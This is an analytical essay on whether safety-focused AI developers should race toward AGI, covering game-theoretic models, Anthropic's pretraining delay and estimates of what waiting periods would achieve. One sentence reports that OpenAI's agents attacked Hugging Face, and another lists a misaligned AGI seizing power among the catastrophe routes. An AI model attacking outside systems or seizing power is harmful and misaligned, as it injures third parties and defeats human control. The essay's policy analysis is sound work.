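Anthropic is the best-known company built on this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that he began working on the risks of AI in 2016 and asked himself whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the danger depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could reduce it across the whole industry. He had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

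Other developers accept much of this. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued, like Amodei, that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries getting AGI before authoritarian ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants policies that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made plans for advanced AI to help with safety research.

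### "Someone else will do it"

Somebody will almost certainly take the fast route. But a developer deciding whether to join needs to know what its own decision would change, including when AGI arrives and how dangerous the other projects are.

Suppose three developers are equally likely to reach AGI first, and each would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. A fourth developer joins with the same chance of winning, but it is more careful, so its risk is only 20%. The average risk falls from 30% to 27.5%. Now suppose that the newcomer's money, staff and published results bring AGI forward by two years, and that each lost year of preparation adds two percentage points to every project's risk. The average risk is then 31.5%, higher than if the careful developer had stayed out. In this example, joining increases the risk if it brings AGI forward by more than fifteen months.

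The case for joining is stronger for a developer that will probably finish first. If the newcomer had a 60% chance of finishing first, the average risk would fall to 24%, and the newcomer could bring AGI forward by up to three years before it did more harm than good. But such a developer would probably also speed up the field more. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and calls this a real tension in Anthropic's strategy.

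That acceleration may be growing, because the leading companies now use their models to build the next ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

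If the leading developer dropped out, the runner-up would build the first AGI instead, so the direct delay would be about as long as the leader's lead. If that lead is three months, a single company is nearly right to argue that someone else will build AGI anyway. The argument is less convincing for several careful companies together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three with the best safety grades, can each truthfully say that the other two would continue without it, but progress would probably have been much slower if all three had stayed out.

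A company could also test the claim that its rivals won't stop. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and start again if the others don't follow. If they don't, the company loses only the time it takes to find out. The plan's weakness is that somebody has to judge whether rivals are following, and Irving observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence of this kind.

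### What the winner would control

The argument assumes that the leader will have great influence. The most extreme version of the argument holds that AGI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring this much power. They also argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it is likely to win.

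They define racing as a policy driven mainly by the goal of getting to AGI before anyone else. A country that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to hold back its competitors. Amodei denies that Anthropic is racing, and writes that its strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But a company can cause a race without intending to if its success frightens its rivals.

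Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AGI could seize power. People who control an obedient AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A series of rapid disruptions could together cause a collapse. People could also gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control of society.

This list is a serious problem for the argument, because much of a careful developer's work addresses only the first danger. A company that solved alignment would have an AGI that did what its owners wanted, and rivals might find that more frightening than an unreliable one. Careful developers can also try to prevent misuse, but a foreign government has little reason to trust them with that much power. A rival may consider a preventive attack even if the technology is safe.

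The two philosophers set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If two countries both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

One of their objections is that a country's choice can influence its rival's. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does, in which case the United States gets 2. If the United States holds back, it gets 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races. Holding back is then better on average if the chance that China races anyway is below one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this threshold is only illustrative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* supports their conclusion with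 the judgement that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

This objection is more convincing about governments than about companies. American AI companies already compete for customers and staff, and would keep competing if one of them left. For a company, what matters is how much harder its presence makes the others race.

### Why a greater danger may not slow the race

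Tan (2025, revised May 2026) shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* why developers may not hold back even when the danger is great. His model has two players in a race, each deciding when to deploy AGI.

In a simplified version, *V* is the value of winning, *p* is the chance that the first AGI causes a catastrophe, and *D* is the loss each player would suffer from the catastrophe. The player who deploys first can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. The player who comes second wins nothing but suffers the same loss if there is a catastrophe, so it can expect −*pD*. The advantage of going first is the difference, (1 − *p*)*V*, which doesn't depend on *D*.

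For example, let *V* be 100, *p* 30% and *D* 500. Going first is worth −80 and coming second −150, so each player rushes to deploy, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the payoffs fall to −1,430 and −1,500, but the advantage of going first is still 70. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In this example, it covers prizes below about 214 when *D* is 500 and below about 2,143 when *D* is 5,000.

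The result holds only if a catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever causes it, and the winner would take nearly the whole prize. It also requires each player to expect the other to deploy. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

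Careful developers would add that they are less likely to cause a catastrophe than their rivals. If the careful player's AGI has a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 30%, going first is worth −20 to it, and letting the rival win is still worth −150. The advantage of going first rises from 70 to 130. Here *D* no longer cancels out, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason the careful player has to hurry. This is the best version of the argument for the fast route, but a careless developer who mistakenly believes it is the careful one would find it just as convincing. If both players think they are the safer one, fear of catastrophe gives both more reason to race.

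Tan suggests two remedies. Governments could make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, so that the loss no longer falls equally on everyone. With two players, the liability would have to be at least twice the harm the catastrophe would do to each. Nobody could collect it after human extinction, but Tan argues that it would still deter developers, who can't know in advance whether people would survive a failure. Alternatively, companies could pledge to share the prize, as in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled.

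Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Events in 2026 are some evidence against this. Amodei gives the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and OpenAI paused some training after the attack. These responses were limited, but they would be hard to explain if each company believed second place was worthless. The real race may be less winner-takes-all than the one Tan describes, which leaves more room for agreement.

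### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why safety research might depend on progress at the frontier. Researchers can't be sure that what they learn from a weak model will hold for a much stronger one. More capable models can also do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems.

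Amodei uses the first reason to explain why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models at that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

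That supports his decision to keep building in 2023, but it weakens the case for building the next model quickly. If safety researchers can spend years studying existing models, they don't yet need better ones. Amodei accepts this and now wants to slow down. Anyone who thought the models of 2024 or 2025 already offered enough to study could have made the same argument then.

Researchers who need advanced models also don't have to build them. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. But outsiders need a company's permission, and developers can run experiments during training that would be difficult for them.

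Working inside a leading company doesn't guarantee resources for safety either. OpenAI promised its alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but reportedly broke that commitment, and disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this as a reason to think OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher may be obsolete. A race also makes it harder to apply safety research findings, because a company in a hurry has less time to change a model before starting on the next.

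### Setting standards from the front

Amodei calls his theory of how one company can improve the others a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices help it attract staff and customers, which gives its rivals a reason to copy them. When a recruit joins because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

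A newcomer's effect on its rivals could make a large difference. In the earlier four-developer case, joining raised the total risk from 30% to 31.5% because it brought AGI forward by two years. If the newcomer's example also made each rival four percentage points safer, the total would fall to 28.5%, making joining worthwhile. But if the extra competition made each rival four points more dangerous, the total would rise to 34.5%.

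The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic leads its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race to match its models. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the effect is weaker from there.

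Access for outside evaluators is the best recent example of a standard that may be spreading. Anthropic committed in September to giving them access, and Amodei reports that the White House has since advocated similar steps across the industry. But Anthropic and three of its rivals have also weakened their pledges to pause, which suggests that weaker commitments can spread too.

A leader that sets standards may also favour those that suit its business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's warning about commercial races but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, which shows that leading developers can agree that the race is dangerous, but they might not choose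 rules that would make them lose their position.

### Spending a lead on safety

The writer Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as an openly nationalist race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". He is uncomfortable with both. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he would prefer a pause by everyone, including governments, or failing that, a pause among the most careful companies.

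Anthropic's recent behaviour gives some idea of how much safety work a lead allows. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and others reported. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

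The AI Futures Project reached a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the model forecasts when AI will automate programming based on how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) this requires. One way the group sets that amount is by estimating how much AI already speeds up programmers and extrapolating the trend. For Anthropic's delay, the group assumed that pretraining would stop for six weeks but research and development would continue.

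That assumption explains most of the difference between six weeks and three days. Anthropic's researchers can still improve their methods during the delay with the help of the models they already have, so they lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. As a rough illustration, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, they would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

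Amodei and Lifland could therefore both be right. Six weeks is a long time to keep a product from customers, but it may hardly affect when AI becomes dangerous. This suggests that a careful developer such as Anthropic can give its staff six more weeks to prepare a training run without losing much of its lead in research, but also that the delay would give society little extra time to prepare.

The estimate leaves out the quality of the work done in those six weeks. Better security could protect a lead of several months if it prevents a rival from stealing the model. The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down more. The outcome also depends on whether rivals follow Anthropic's example or use the time to overtake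 it.

Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new model for AI research. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay the automation of AI research and office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

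| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These delays are longer than the delay from postponing a single training run because waiting after every model slows each step towards the next. They are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delays would be this long only if developers kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, when they would be most tempted to break it.

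Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Anthropic couldn't provide it alone either, because a company three months ahead of its nearest rival can wait only three months before losing its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

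Leading developers are also looking for ways to slow down together. Amodei's plan includes coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI better. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other measures, partly because developers could game it.

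A developer with a two-year lead could take the time Amodei wants without anyone's agreement. But if nobody else would build AGI for another two years, the developer could no longer justify its work by saying that someone else would do it just as soon. It would have to keep its methods secret, protect its models from theft and actually wait, or everyone would have less time before AGI than if it had never joined the race.
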